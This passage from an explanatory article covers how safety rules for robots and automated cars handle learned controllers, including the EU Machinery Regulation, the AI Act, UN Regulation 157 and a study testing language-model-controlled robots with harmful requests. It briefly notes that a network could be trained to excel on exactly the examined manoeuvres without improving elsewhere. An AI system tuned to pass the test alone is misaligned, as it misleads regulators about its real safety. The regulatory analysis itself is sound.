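By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for one robot. Manufacturers calculate the failure rate instead. They know roughly how often relays, sensors and circuits break, and they can work out how rarely two independent circuits will fail together. For software, they follow a strict development process in which engineers write down what each function must do and check the program against that description.

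Neither method suits a large network. Its errors come from unfamiliar inputs rather than worn parts, and a second copy would make the same mistake at the same time. Nobody can write down what every weight is for. The standards therefore allow a company to use a learned policy, but make it very difficult to give that policy responsibility for a safety function. Most companies will find it easier to let the network choose the movements and have conventional software enforce the limits.

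Cutting the power to an ordinary robot arm is usually safe, because brakes hold it in place, but a two-legged humanoid robot without power falls over and may land on the person who switched it off. An ISO group is working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance. In a survey by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA (*Safety Study AI Innovation Center*, 2025), 54% of participants expected additional safety challenges with humanoids, 33% weren't sure how to integrate them safely, and 13% thought safe integration was possible without additional challenges.

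### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers most robots. If a machine uses a "self-evolving" learned system to perform a safety function, an outside body must assess that system before the machine is sold. The manufacturer must consider hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must record data about its safety-related decisions.

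The outside assessment is required only if the learned system performs a safety function. A learned policy that folds laundry doesn't need it if conventional software keeps the arms away from people. This encourages companies to keep safety functions separate from the learned policy, which is probably good for safety. But no outside body then has to examine whether the policy would mix bleach and ammonia if told to, a danger that no conventional safety function covers. It is also debatable whether the term "self-evolving" describes the many deployed networks whose weights never change after training.

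The requirement for a defined task fits a robot that puts brackets in trays. It is much harder to apply to a household robot that accepts any spoken request. A manufacturer could define the task as "housework", but that would limit very little.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, good data, logging, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. In 2026, the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by other EU safety laws. Their fit with the machinery rules is less settled, so the Machinery Regulation is the more immediate concern for most robot makers. The Act's duties suit learned systems better than the robot standards do because they cover the training data and the whole life of the product, but they set no maximum failure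 rate and leave much of the detail to technical standards.

### Rules for automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157, the first for automated driving, took effect in 2021 and covers cars that keep their lane on motorways. It sets out what the car must do in specific situations, including how much distance it must keep and which sudden lane changes by other drivers it must handle. An examiner can check these requirements on a test track, but a developer could train a network to do well on exactly those manoeuvres without improving it much elsewhere.

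The broader rules that a UN working party agreed in draft in January 2026 rely more on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Authorities would audit the manufacturer's safety management, run their own tests and require reports once the cars are on the road. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles already work similarly, and manufacturers who use simulation as evidence must show that it is credible. A safety case can accommodate a learned controller because nobody has to explain each line of the program. Its weakness is that the examiner has to judge an argument that the manufacturer wrote, mostly using the manufacturer's data.

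Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than Waymo's benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. But no statistics exist for how often careful and competent drivers crash, so regulators will have to judge individual situations or estimate a rate.

The United States has no federal approval process for a car's driving software. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet existing safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags, and NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall afterwards. States such as California also require their own permits. A recall depends on the company being able to identify a defect, correct it and show that the correction worked. When the defect is a tendency learned from millions of recordings, whether the correction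 worked is another statistical question, which can take a long time to answer, as NHTSA's review of Waymo's school-bus fix shows.

Robots outside factories have even less oversight of this kind. Lindahl (2025) describes a study that tested robots controlled by language models in kitchens and in homes with older people, using harmful requests based partly on FBI reports about abuse. The researchers want independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. This would need a rule for when a model has changed enough to require a new certificate. Meanwhile, people injured by a robot would have to rely on product-liability, warranty and consumer-protection laws, which the Oxford Martin School says are still untested in such cases.
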